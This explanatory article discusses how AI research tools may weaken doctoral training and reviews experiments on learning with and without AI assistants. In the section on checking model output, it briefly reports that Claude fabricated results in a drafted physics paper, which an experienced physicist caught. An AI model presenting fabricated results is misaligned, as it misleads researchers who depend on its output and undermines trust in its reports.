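# How AI tools change the way researchers learn their craft

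## What does research training teach, and why might AI interrupt it?

Research training teaches students to do original research without help. In most fields it takes the form of a doctorate (PhD), in which a student spends several years on open problems under a supervisor, an established researcher who suggests the problems and criticises the results. Students learn partly from lectures and textbooks, but mostly by reading papers, writing code, attempting proofs or running experiments, and making many mistakes. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work. A student who hands it over may produce the same paper but learn less, and researchers in several fields have begun to argue about how much less and whether it matters.

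### A doctorate as an apprenticeship

Supervisors usually choose a new doctoral student's first project. Minas Karamanis, a cosmologist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the typical choice in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an essay on his blog Ergosphere. The project is small, well defined and almost certainly solvable, because other people have solved similar problems. The supervisor could finish it in a month or two, but the student will need about a year.

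The student spends much of that year on mistakes. They get stuck on a coordinate system, or misread a sign convention in a key paper and spend two weeks chasing an error of a factor of two. The supervisor's advice at the weekly meeting is ordinary: read the paper again, check the units, and think about what the answer should look like before looking at the code's output. The year ends with a publishable paper that is correct and mildly useful, but for Karamanis "the deliverable is the scientist that comes out the other end".

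*Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), a study of PhD researchers, likewise says that doctoral tasks both contribute to scientific output and teach the student knowledge, method and judgement. In *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026), David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, writes that reading, classes and repeating classic measurements are not enough to make an astrophysicist, because part of the craft is planning a measurement that nobody has made and placing it in the existing literature. Students therefore have to train on live research, not just on exercises with known answers, so anything that speeds up the research also affects their training.

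Some of what students learn this way is explicit technique, such as a statistical method or a programming language. Research judgement is harder to acquire, which is the ability to choose a worthwhile question, see that a result is suspect, and know which check would settle it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), whose title refers to leaving most of a project to AI and steering it in plain language, traces this ability to particular tedious tasks. A student who spends weeks rebuilding a baseline, the existing method against which a new one has to compete, gets a feel for what can go wrong in a body of code. Writing and rewriting a survey of related work teaches the student to tell a real contribution from an incremental one. After enough of this work, the student develops an instinct for when a result is "too clean to be real".

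Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words. The usual reference is the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 work. Watching an expert does not reliably transfer this knowledge either. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which is about AI systems that learn from professionals, notes that many different models of the world fit any finite set of observations of what an expert does. A student watching a supervisor presumably faces the same difficulty. But some of the know-how may be possible to write down. Hogg describes a folklore in astrophysics about how to observe, clean data and organise projects. Most of it never appears in print, and he would welcome an attempt to write it down.

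### What AI can do in research as of December 2026

The tools discussed here are mostly AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, using tools such as a code editor or web search. They have improved quickly. In February 2026 Hogg still called the models' output "slop", while assuming that they would get much better. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, says that certain points of one mathematical function all lie on a single line. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day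 with several proof-checking programs.

First-year students do not work on the Riemann hypothesis, so a more modest experiment is more relevant to training. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic or a field, access to the literature and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part of this work they checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months, and they do not claim that all of it is correct or new.

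They conclude that agents now do the small, clearly specified parts of senior colleagues' projects through which newcomers traditionally learned a field. That leaves beginners with work that used to come last in a career, the group leader's job of choosing the direction, dividing up the work and deciding which results to trust.

Reports from other fields also describe agents doing the kind of work that students train on. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents carrying out analyses in particle physics, where writing code had become nearly synonymous with being a graduate student. According to *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), doctoral programmes in social science teach students to run regressions, code interviews, write literature reviews and answer reviewers, and agents can do all four. The overlap exists largely because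 supervisors pick beginners' projects that are small, well specified and known to be solvable, and the same properties make a project easy to give to an agent.

### Alice and Bob

Karamanis illustrated the worry with a story that has since become a common way to express it. A new assistant professor of astrophysics gives two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, projects of equal difficulty. Alice has to build programs that measure a statistical signature in galaxy-clustering data, while Bob gets a different signal and dataset. Alice spends the year reading with a pencil in hand, getting confused, and slowly building a working understanding. Bob uses an AI agent that summarises the papers, explains the statistics, debugs his code and its own faulty fixes, and finally writes the paper. His weekly updates look just like Alice's, and each student publishes one solid paper after minor revisions.

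Alice and Bob have had the same year by any measure a hiring committee or funding body applies. But Alice can now follow an unfamiliar paper, write a statistical model from scratch, and sense that something is off in a plot before she checks. Without the agent, Bob is "still a first-year student who hasn't started yet".

Karamanis invented both students, and he assumes the disputed point, that a year of delegated work teaches a student almost nothing. Real evidence would have to come from measuring how well people perform once the AI is taken away. His own experience is weaker evidence, but still useful. He and most of his research group use agents, and he says his colleagues get good results because they know what the code should do before they ask for it. They learned the trade before they started using the tools. Among students now entering the field, he sees many who turn to the agent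 before the textbook.

That difference in sequence separates two kinds of harm, and writers on medical training have established names for them. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses *deskilling* for losing a capability that a clinician already has and *never-skilling* for never developing it. (He also lists *mis-skilling*, in which a person absorbs a model's errors into their later reasoning.) Karamanis's experienced colleagues risk deskilling. Bob's problem is never-skilling, a failure of skill formation, the process by which a person becomes able to do something unaided that they could not do before. Never-skilling is harder to detect. A tester can compare a deskilled doctor with the same doctor a year earlier, but Bob has no earlier, better performance to compare against, so the only useful comparison is with somebody like Alice.

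It also matters what Bob asked the agent to do. Delegation means having a model do a task, or the thinking within it, in one's place. People can use a model heavily without delegating much of what they are there to learn. In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) distinguish students who *substitute* a model for some of their learning activities, such as by having it solve practice exercises, from students who *complement* those activities, such as by asking it for explanations. Karamanis makes a similar distinction. He doesn't object to using a model as a sounding board or to look up a forgotten plotting command, but he does object when it chooses the method, interprets the data or writes the argument.

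Bob's year shows that it is not always easy to tell from a request alone whether a student is using AI to complement their own practice or to replace it. When he asked for an explanation of a statistical method, he did what a complementing student does, but it counted as complement use only if he then tried the method himself. Lehmann and colleagues allow for this, warning that students who rely on a model to explain concepts may unintentionally reduce their own mental effort.

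### Whom the research is for

Hogg's white paper is the best-known reply to the objection that the story of Alice and Bob doesn't matter, because science needs results and Bob delivered one. The paper grew out of an incident in Hogg's department, which Sokol (2026) recounts in *The Last Astronomers*. In September 2025 a guest speaker at New York University ran an AI system called Denario while he talked, and finished papers appeared on the screen behind him. He told the audience, mostly graduate students, that the field no longer needed graduate students. One of the students, Matthew Daunt, met Hogg straight afterwards and told him, "I'm not cattle."

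Hogg argues that people are always the ends of astrophysics and never merely its means, a principle he takes from Immanuel Kant's ethics. A professor must therefore employ a student because the student will benefit, not only because the work needs doing. This is why Hogg is uncomfortable when people say a model does some task "better than a graduate student". Nobody minds that a calculator does long division better than a twelve-year-old, because twelve-year-olds have little need to do long division. But doctoral students do need to write code, read the literature and visualise results, because that is how they become scientists.

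Hogg's argument relies on his claim that astrophysics has no "clinical value", by which he means that nothing practical depends on its answers. Nobody's life changes if the universe is 13.79 billion years old and not 13.77. He allows that there might be room for debate in sciences whose results do help people, and others have argued that side. Gusev and Bernal Neira imagine someone typing a request to make progress on curing cancer, and agents finding the cure three years later. They say this is plainly a win for the world, whatever it does to the careers of cancer researchers. Hogg also has opponents within astrophysics. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, told Sokol that she loves chasing the truth, and that holding back better tools so that people can feel they made the discovery is "very narcissistic, in a way".

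Hogg considers two extreme policies and rejects both. Under one, *let-them-cook*, models would freely design, carry out and publish research, while astronomers would mostly read and discuss the output. He grants that this would deliver many of the benefits of astrophysics, including new knowledge. But he argues that a model finishes in minutes a project that takes a capable team months, which makes it roughly 10<sup>5</sup> times faster, and that the computers astronomers control in the United States could run something like 10<sup>4</sup> copies at once. Together they would produce papers at perhaps a billion times the rate of a single human researcher. Nobody could read the papers, let alone check them, and there would eventually be no astrophysicists, because people learn astrophysics only by doing it.

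Under *ban-and-punish*, the field would outlaw all but the most menial uses of AI. Astrophysics would be practiced much as it was in 2019, and Hogg likes most of what that would preserve. But enforcement would become an arms race between detectors and models that are increasingly hard to detect. A ban would also violate academic freedom, waste the public money that funds the work, and hurt early-career researchers most. Hogg believes that a middle way must exist but admits that he may not be able to find it. His closest attempt is a colleague's rule of thumb that researchers should ask of a model only what they would ask of a fellow scientist who is not a co-author. Such a scientist might help speed up a piece of code but would not write it.

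### The worry as an argument

Set out in steps, the case that AI endangers research training rests on four premises:

1. Researchers form their judgement by doing the work and failing at it.
2. Delegation removes that practice.
3. Checking a model's work takes the judgement that the practice would have formed.
4. Existing incentives will not correct the loss.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, students who delegate end up like Bob. That alone would be bad in Hogg's view, because he sees the students as the purpose of the work. Premise 3 should trouble even people who care only about results, because it implies that a field of researchers like Bob could not tell good machine output from bad. If premise 4 also holds, the problem will persist.

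The argument depends most on premise 1, and its advocates hold a strong version of it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) claims that the struggle of writing a poor first draft, or of debugging without help, is how a student absorbs a discipline's tacit knowledge. A weaker version would say that struggle is one of several ways to learn, and that a good explanation can sometimes replace it. Karamanis argues against handing over only the boring parts, because nobody can tell in advance which parts are formative. A student may learn only three years later which afternoon of debugging mattered. If he is wrong about that, students could safely hand over the boring parts.

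A student who delegates a task to an AI tool loses the practice of doing it, almost by definition. The effect over a whole doctorate is an open question, because the student may spend the saved hours practising something else, or may work through the model's output so thoroughly that the difficulty returns. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* allows for the second possibility, but only for students who question the output rather than copy it.

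*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* illustrates premise 3 with difference-in-differences, a method social scientists often use to estimate the effect of a policy. It compares the change over time in a group that the policy affected with the change in a group that it did not, and is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. A student who has worked through an awkward example by hand can see when AI-written code tests that assumption wrongly, which a student who only knows how to run the software package cannot do. Physicists similarly report that Matthew Schwartz of Harvard caught fabricated results in a paper that Claude had drafted for him because he had decades of experience with such calculations. Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, fears that the next generation will lack the expertise to supervise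 agents at all, and *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* describes a possible vicious cycle in which weaker supervision leads to worse research, and worse research to heavier dependence on agents. The premise is limited to research that a program cannot verify step by step. That covers most research, but in cases like the Riemann proof, spotting an error in the reasoning does not require a human reader with good instincts.

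The case for premise 4 begins with the fact that Alice and Bob look the same on paper. Departments need publications to justify their funding, and most doctoral students leave academia within a few years, so the institution that trained Bob will seldom be affected by what he did not learn. Karamanis doesn't consider Bob foolish, since hiring rewards the number of papers and an agent might give him three where Alice has one. But Karamanis thinks researchers eventually need judgement to pick good problems and supervise other people's work, and by then the years set aside for acquiring it are over.

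## Why would struggling and failing build skill?

Psychologists tested versions of premise 1 long before language models existed, mostly on tasks much smaller than a doctorate. Their results support part of it. Some difficulties make learning last longer, others only waste a beginner's time, and learners are bad at telling which is which.

### Performance and learning

A student's work shows what they can do now, with whatever help is at hand, but it is weaker evidence of what they could do next month. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use *performance* for the temporary level of skill that a teacher can observe during or just after practice, and *learning* for relatively permanent changes that survive a delay and carry over to new situations. Learning can happen without a visible gain in performance. In a 1930 experiment, rats that found no food in a maze kept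 making errors for ten days, but once food appeared on day 11, they quickly did about as well as rats that had been fed there from the start.

The reverse also happens, and it resembles Bob's case. Soderstrom and Bjork review an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor (2007) in which college students learned to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Everyone got the same practice problems and saw the full solution after each one. One group did all the problems on one solid before moving to the next, while the other did them in mixed order. During practice the first group solved 89% of the problems and the mixed group 60%, but on a test a week later the first group solved 20% and the mixed group 63%.

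The likely reason is that students practising in blocks don't have to choose a method. A student on their third spheroid problem in a row knows which formula to use before reading it, whereas mixed practice makes them choose every time, as the test did. Choosing the method is also the part closest to research judgement, since software can usually run a statistical test once somebody has picked the right one. In *Interleaved Practice Improves Mathematics Learning*, Hartwig and Rohrer recommend mixed practice for any mathematics course. A larger trial in 54 classes, with an unannounced test a month later, supports their recommendation.

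Robert Bjork and his colleagues call such conditions *desirable difficulties* because they make practice harder and slower but make the learning last longer. A difficulty is desirable only if people do better later because of it, and many difficulties don't have that effect.

### How difficulty could help

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, and the best established is retrieval. Recalling something strengthens the memory more than seeing it again does. Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students read a passage and then either reread it or write down what they could remember. The rereaders recalled more of the ideas after five minutes (81% against 75%) but fewer after a week (42% against 56%). Producing a right answer also seems to help more than recognising one. Kang, McDermott and Roediger (2007) found that an early short-answer test helped memory more than an early multiple-choice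 test, even when the final test was multiple choice. Following somebody else's derivation and agreeing with each line is presumably closer to recognising an answer than to producing one.

A second mechanism is generation, which means trying to produce an answer before seeing one. The attempt brings to mind what the learner already knows about the problem, which helps them connect the real answer to it. Seeing the answer first tends to prevent this. In several classroom studies, students who had already learned the standard formula just plugged numbers into it when given a problem designed to make them invent one. The supervisor in Karamanis's essay is asking for generation when he wants the student to make a prediction before running the code.

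People can also learn from errors, provided they find out that they made them. Soderstrom and Bjork describe trainees who practised troubleshooting a simulated chemical plant. Those who worked on highly varied problems made more mistakes during practice but solved more new problems afterwards. The mistakes may have been a by-product of the variety, which could have improved learning by itself. Loibl and Leuders tested errors more directly. Students who were prompted to explain their own mistakes during the lesson that followed understood the concept better than students who heard a lecture and had to connect it to their mistakes on their own.

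Finally, a failed attempt shows learners what they don't know. When people reread material and then estimate how well they know each fact, their estimates barely correlate with their later scores. Their estimates are much more accurate after they test themselves. In The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*, Tim Requarth, who writes about AI in science, describes a similar experience with writing a grant proposal. The aims page seems clear in his head, but he can't make it coherent on paper, and after an hour he realises that the problem is his thinking rather than his wording.

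All of these mechanisms rely on mental work that a model could do for the student. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that an assistant that does this work by default would also take away chances to learn, though she does not claim this has happened across the population.

### Productive failure

Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zürich, turned several of these ideas into a teaching method called *productive failure*. Students first attempt a problem they have not been taught to solve, often in small groups, and most of them fail. The teacher then compares their attempts with the standard solution and explains the concept. A common topic is variance, the statistical measure of spread. Students might see how many goals several footballers scored each season and have to invent a way to measure who was most consistent.

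In a typical experiment, a comparison group gets the lesson first and solves problems afterwards. Both groups then take the same test, which may measure how well they carry out the procedure, understand the concept, and apply it in unfamiliar situations, which is called *transfer*.

Sinha and Kapur (2021) pooled 166 such comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried the problem first scored 0.36 standard deviations (SD) higher on conceptual understanding and transfer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), where one SD is the typical spread of scores in a group. There was essentially no difference in how well they carried out procedures (−0.03 SD). Failing first therefore helped students understand a method and use it elsewhere, which is closer to what a researcher needs than skill at carrying it out.

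The same paper also gives a larger figure, 0.87 SD, meant to correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results. Such corrections normally shrink an effect, and this one used only the statistically significant results, so 0.36 is the safer number.

Even that number needs some caution, partly because Kapur invented the method he was evaluating. *Problem solving before instruction (PS‐I) to promote learning and motivation* (2023), the plan for a further review, points out that the search behind the number covered only papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the founding work on productive failure. About half of the comparisons assigned whole classes, instead of individual students, to each condition, and those classes often differed in more than the order of teaching.

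Few of the studies recorded how many students failed, so failure itself may not be what helps. The effect was larger (0.56 SD) when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own attempts, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the explanation afterwards. Both groups also got the full lesson and did some problem solving. No student struggled alone for months, as Alice did, or had the problem solved for them, as Bob did, so the experiments don't test the difference between their two years.

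### The case for showing beginners the answer

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, leads to nearly the opposite advice. It starts from the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new things at once. Some of the load on working memory is *intrinsic*, meaning that it comes from the material itself. The rest is *extraneous* and comes from things like a confusing layout or a hunt for missing information. As the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains, extraneous load can leave too little capacity for the material. A beginner who tries one step after another on a hard problem may give the search so much attention that they reach the answer without noticing the pattern that would solve the next problem.

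The remedy is a *worked example*, a problem with its full solution written out. The worked-example effect is the finding that beginners who study such solutions learn more than beginners who spend the same time solving equivalent problems unaided. On this view, Alice wasted much of her confused year, and Bob could have learned well from his agent's explanations if he had gone on to use them.

But the advantage reverses as people learn more, which is called the *expertise reversal effect*. Steps that guide a novice are redundant for someone who already knows them, and reading them takes attention away from work that person could do alone. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues of 176 effects from 60 studies. It found that novices learned about half a standard deviation more with a lot of support than with little, while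 advanced learners did better with less. According to The eLearning Coach, helping novices made more difference than withholding help from advanced learners. A teacher who is unsure of a student's level should therefore probably err towards helping, at least on tasks like the ones in these studies.

"Expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task, as the Chartered College of Teaching stresses, not professional standing. A third-year doctoral student may be advanced in the statistics they use every week and a novice with data from a new instrument, so the right amount of help could change from one day to the next as their tasks change.

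The case for letting novices struggle (productive failure) and the case for sparing them (the worked-example effect) conflict less once the conditions for each are clear. Most teenagers have some idea of what a consistent footballer is, so their attempts to measure consistency are relevant to the lesson, which follows soon after. Sinha and Kapur found no benefit from trying first among children in grades two to five, who did slightly better when taught first. They suggest that young children may not have enough relevant knowledge. They also cite work suggesting that the benefit of trying first may shrink as the material becomes more complex.

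Teaching first also did slightly better for general skills such as changing only one factor at a time in an experiment. This exception is a problem for premise 1, because these skills are the closest thing in the meta-analysis to research training. Chase and Klahr suggest that it arises because students can't tell from the task when they have failed. A student asked to find out whether a factor matters may instead try to produce the best outcome, succeed, and never notice that they answered a different question. Researchers have the same problem, since a wrong analysis can produce a plausible plot.

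### Which struggle teaches

These findings fit together fairly well if struggle teaches only under three conditions. The learner has to know enough to make a relevant attempt, because otherwise they are guessing. The effort has to go into the thing they are trying to learn. They also have to find out before long whether they were right and why, or they may practise the mistake.

How much a student learns from spending two weeks tracking down a factor-of-two error depends on how she looks for it. If she predicts how the result should change under each convention, checks, and eventually finds the cause, she is retrieving knowledge, generating answers and correcting errors, and will probably read the next paper's conventions more carefully. If she changes lines of code at random until the number comes out right, she learns much less. A broken software installation might take just as long to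 fix and teach her almost nothing about cosmology. The experiments don't show when a supervisor should step in. Productive-failure lessons last from a few hours to a few days, so they give no evidence on whether the second week of being stuck adds anything to the first.

This supports the weaker version of premise 1, but the strong version is hard to reconcile with the worked-example effect. Karamanis's claim that nobody can tell in advance which boring parts build skill also looks too strong, because some chores clearly have little to do with the skill being learned. He may be right about the many other chores, and students are not in a good position to judge for themselves which of those matter.

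### Why learners misjudge their own learning

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, compared what students learned with what they thought they had learned. They randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses at Harvard to two versions of a class with the same content and handouts. In one version an experienced, highly rated instructor lectured, and in the other the students took an active part. The groups swapped for a second topic. After each class the students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", and then took a test.

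Students in the active classes scored higher but felt they had learned less. The Hechinger Report says the researchers repeated the experiment the following semester, with the same result, and that almost 150 students took part. The researchers think students read the extra effort as a sign that they are learning badly, and that a smooth lecture makes them feel they understand the material.

This mismatch does not always appear. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar randomised crossover with 146 second-year medical students. Active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 SD, mostly among students with weaker earlier grades, and raised the feeling of learning by 0.56 SD. These students had met team-based learning the year before, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before the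 instructor explained the answer. Perhaps short, familiar difficulty doesn't feel like failure. Together, the two experiments suggest that the feeling of learning is unreliable but not always wrong.

In TheScienceBreaker, the Harvard researchers advise teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. This message is good for morale but only sometimes true. Requarth writes that when he struggles with his aims page, he may be tired, short of the right words, or missing a step in his reasoning. Only the last is worth the struggle, yet all three feel the same. He concludes that writers can tell which kind of struggle they had only afterwards, by whether it produced an insight, and by then it is too late to decide whether to ask a model for help. He doubts that experienced scientists do any better.

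The research on self-testing is slightly more encouraging. Students can't reliably tell by feel whether they have understood an explanation, but they can check by trying to reproduce the argument from memory. Bob's weekly meetings went smoothly, so they gave him no reason to test himself this way.

### From a geometry lesson to a doctorate

Most of this evidence comes from small tasks with known answers. Nearly three-quarters of the comparisons in Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis concern mathematics or physics, and the two researchers say the field needs more studies of postgraduates and professionals before drawing conclusions about these groups. In *DIY productive failure* (2019), Chowrira, Smith and colleagues note that the evidence had come mainly from statistical and intuitive concepts, in lessons that learning scientists both designed and taught.

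Spreading practice over time improved recall of Spanish vocabulary eight years after a college course, and spacing sessions a week apart improved surgical performance a month after training. The results on transfer may matter more in research than in school. Pan and Bjork (2020) define transfer as applying what one has learned beyond the situations met in training, which a researcher working on an open problem does most of the time.

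The feedback in these studies carries over less well to research. Rohrer and Taylor's students saw the correct solution immediately after each attempt, and Kapur's students got a lesson built around their attempts. A doctoral student may wait months for a referee to find an error, or never hear about it. A supervisor can shorten the wait, and so could an AI model used to critique the student's attempt. Although AI can remove useful struggle, this faster feedback might make some otherwise unproductive struggle useful.

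No experiment has measured whether years of struggle make someone better at choosing a worthwhile question. Requarth thinks direct evidence on working scientists will probably never exist, because nobody could randomly assign enough of them to either write their own grant proposals or have AI write them, and then follow their careers for a decade.

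## What do people learn when a model writes the code?

The most direct tests of premise 2, that delegation removes the practice through which people learn, come from programming. Students in many fields write code, models write it well, and an experimenter can later take the model away and test what each person knows. In these experiments, people who had AI help learned less than people who didn't, or about the same amount, and those who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who asked for answers. However, most of the evidence comes from sessions of about an hour, and the findings on how people used the AI are weaker than those on whether they had it.

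### An unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a package of ready-made code that lets a Python program do several things at once. All wrote Python at least weekly, and more than half had programmed for seven years or longer, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs: a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the whole solution if they asked.

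Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code, and debugging. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred). Shen and Tamkin also report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.

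The group with the assistant finished only about two minutes sooner on average than the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The difference was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Everyone with the assistant finished, but four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second program.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the assistant saved much more time, because people without it kept getting stuck on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin then gave everyone syntax hints. In the main experiment, most of the time saving disappeared, and the quiz gap was smaller but remained. Much of the work the assistant spared people in the pilot was probably extraneous load, which a few hints can remove just as well.

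Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people in the no-AI group from using AI. In the first pilot, 35% of them used it anyway, and in the next, about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Studies that rely on participants' own reports of whether they used AI may therefore understate the difference it makes.

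### What the errors may have taught

The two groups differed most on the debugging questions and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors. The median participant hit three errors without the assistant and one with it. Many errors were typos, but some came from misunderstanding Trio. For example, a Trio function that has to wait for something needs the keyword "await" in front of it, and a programmer who leaves it out gets a warning that the function was never awaited. To fix this, they have to find out what "await" does, which the quiz tested.

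This fits older evidence that people learn from errors they discover and correct. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not vary how many errors people met and had not planned the comparison between types of question in advance.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

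| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
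| Had code written, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People chose their own way of working, so the table can't show that asking for explanations lets people learn as much as they would without AI. Someone curious enough to ask how the code works might have scored well with no assistant at all. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people's scores. Anthropic's summary likewise says that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

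Typing the code probably doesn't explain the gap, because people who were recorded retyping the assistant's code scored no better than people who pasted it. Time alone isn't enough either, since the people who repeatedly sent their code back for debugging took the longest and scored the lowest. They worked on the problem throughout, but the assistant diagnosed the errors.

The two people in the last row of the table did almost exactly what the four full delegators did until the model produced the code. They differed from the delegators only in what they asked next, which makes delegation hard to police.

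### Remembering one's own code

A quiz straight after the task cannot show whether the gap lasts. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) tested students again two days later. Their analysis covered 55 computer science undergraduates, nearly all with a year or less of experience in the language C. The students had half an hour for three introductory C problems; 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off.

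The students with ChatGPT took 16.4 minutes on average, against 24.1 for the others, and earned higher grades (89% against 69%). They then did worse on ten open questions about the problems and their solutions, scoring 41% immediately and 39% after 48 hours, while the students without AI scored 53% and 52%. The gap was about the same both times, which suggests that the students with ChatGPT learned less during the session but did not forget it any faster.

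When asked to recall a line of their code immediately after submitting it, 85% of the students without AI could do so accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. Two days later the figures were 65% and 45%, and 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall a line even partially, compared with 4% of the others.

These differences are large, but it is less clear what they measure. Someone can forget a line of code and still know how to write it again, and nobody in this experiment had to solve a new problem unaided. The ChatGPT group also spent about a third less time with the material, and Bergh and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the other group remembered more because its members thought harder or because they looked at the problems for longer. Students' own reports suggest that effort was part of the reason. Both groups found the later problems harder, but the effort they reported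 rose less in the ChatGPT group.

The group average also combines two kinds of users. Fifteen of the 29 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the result, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues do not report recall separately for these two groups. Another student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor, asking for hints and questions instead of solutions. The replies were repetitive and contradictory, and the student never finished the second problem. Because the student never reached the third, Bergh and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

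### When the average does not fall

Lehmann and colleagues, who drew the distinction between substitute and complement use, found no average loss in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses and exclusion rules. They recruited students at a German university, most of whom had never written Python. The students had 45 minutes to work through up to 24 short lessons, each with an exercise, and took a 20-question test before and after. A randomly chosen group could consult ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) during the lessons but not the tests.

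In the experiment with 107 students, those with ChatGPT answered 5.4 more questions on the second test than on the first, and those without it answered 4.8 more. In the experiment with 69 students, the gains were 5.0 with ChatGPT and 4.2 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The samples were too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin measured would almost certainly have shown up.

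The incentives may explain why it didn't. Lehmann and colleagues paid students one euro for each correct answer on the final test and made everyone wait the full 45 minutes before taking it. A student who finished an exercise quickly with ChatGPT could only move on to the next one, and had a reason to learn from it. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and told people to work as fast as they could. A doctoral student who has a model write some code and spends the saved afternoon learning something else may be more like Lehmann's participants, while one rushing to meet a conference deadline is probably more like Shen and Tamkin's.

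The two German experiments differed only in whether students could copy and paste. In the larger one, the laboratory's computers accidentally blocked it, so students had to type their questions to ChatGPT and retype its code. Lehmann and colleagues noticed this and ran the smaller experiment three weeks later with copy and paste working. The average number of messages per student rose from 4.45 to 7.71. Most of the extra messages were requests for solutions, while requests for explanations hardly changed. With copy and paste available, students made 42% of their requests for a solution without first trying the exercise.

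This is better evidence about patterns of use than Shen and Tamkin's table, because students did not choose whether they could paste. Students who could paste completed 1.7 more exercises, but they answered 1.4 fewer questions on the final test than students who could not paste and had completed the same number of exercises. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Across both experiments, students who asked for more explanations did slightly better than others who had completed as many exercises, by about a quarter of a question per request.

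Comparing students who had got equally far is a problem, though, because ChatGPT itself affected how far they got. Someone who reaches exercise 18 by pasting might well have reached only exercise 12 alone, so they are not comparable to someone who reaches it by working. For this reason, Bergh and colleagues chose not to adjust their results for time spent. Without the adjustment, enabling copy and paste made almost no difference to final scores. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites these experiments to argue that what matters is how students engage with AI, not whether they use it. That may be right, but the argument relies on exploratory analyses.

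The effect also varied with prior knowledge. Students who scored above the median on the first test benefited more from ChatGPT than those who scored lower. The weaker students who used it also understood less, relative to the number of exercises they had completed, than similar students without it. This is a concern for research training, because students who know a technique least have the most reason to ask a model for it.

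Students with ChatGPT also overestimated their learning by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Shen and Tamkin's participants showed this overconfidence less plainly. Those with the assistant reported learning less than those without it, and some said they had been "lazy".

Lehmann and colleagues also studied a longer period, using two graduate programming courses that each lasted four or five weeks at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They could not see whether the 113 students used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each homework answer resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same question. Submitting code identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 0.18 higher on that question, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.02 lower on later ones. When they used ChatGPT's outages as a natural experiment, the loss on later questions rose to 0.06 and the benefit on the original question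 was no longer detectable. The length of the courses makes these results more relevant to a doctorate than results from an hour in a laboratory. But the later questions were also homework, which students could do with ChatGPT open, so the grades do not measure unaided performance.

### Handing the writing to an agent

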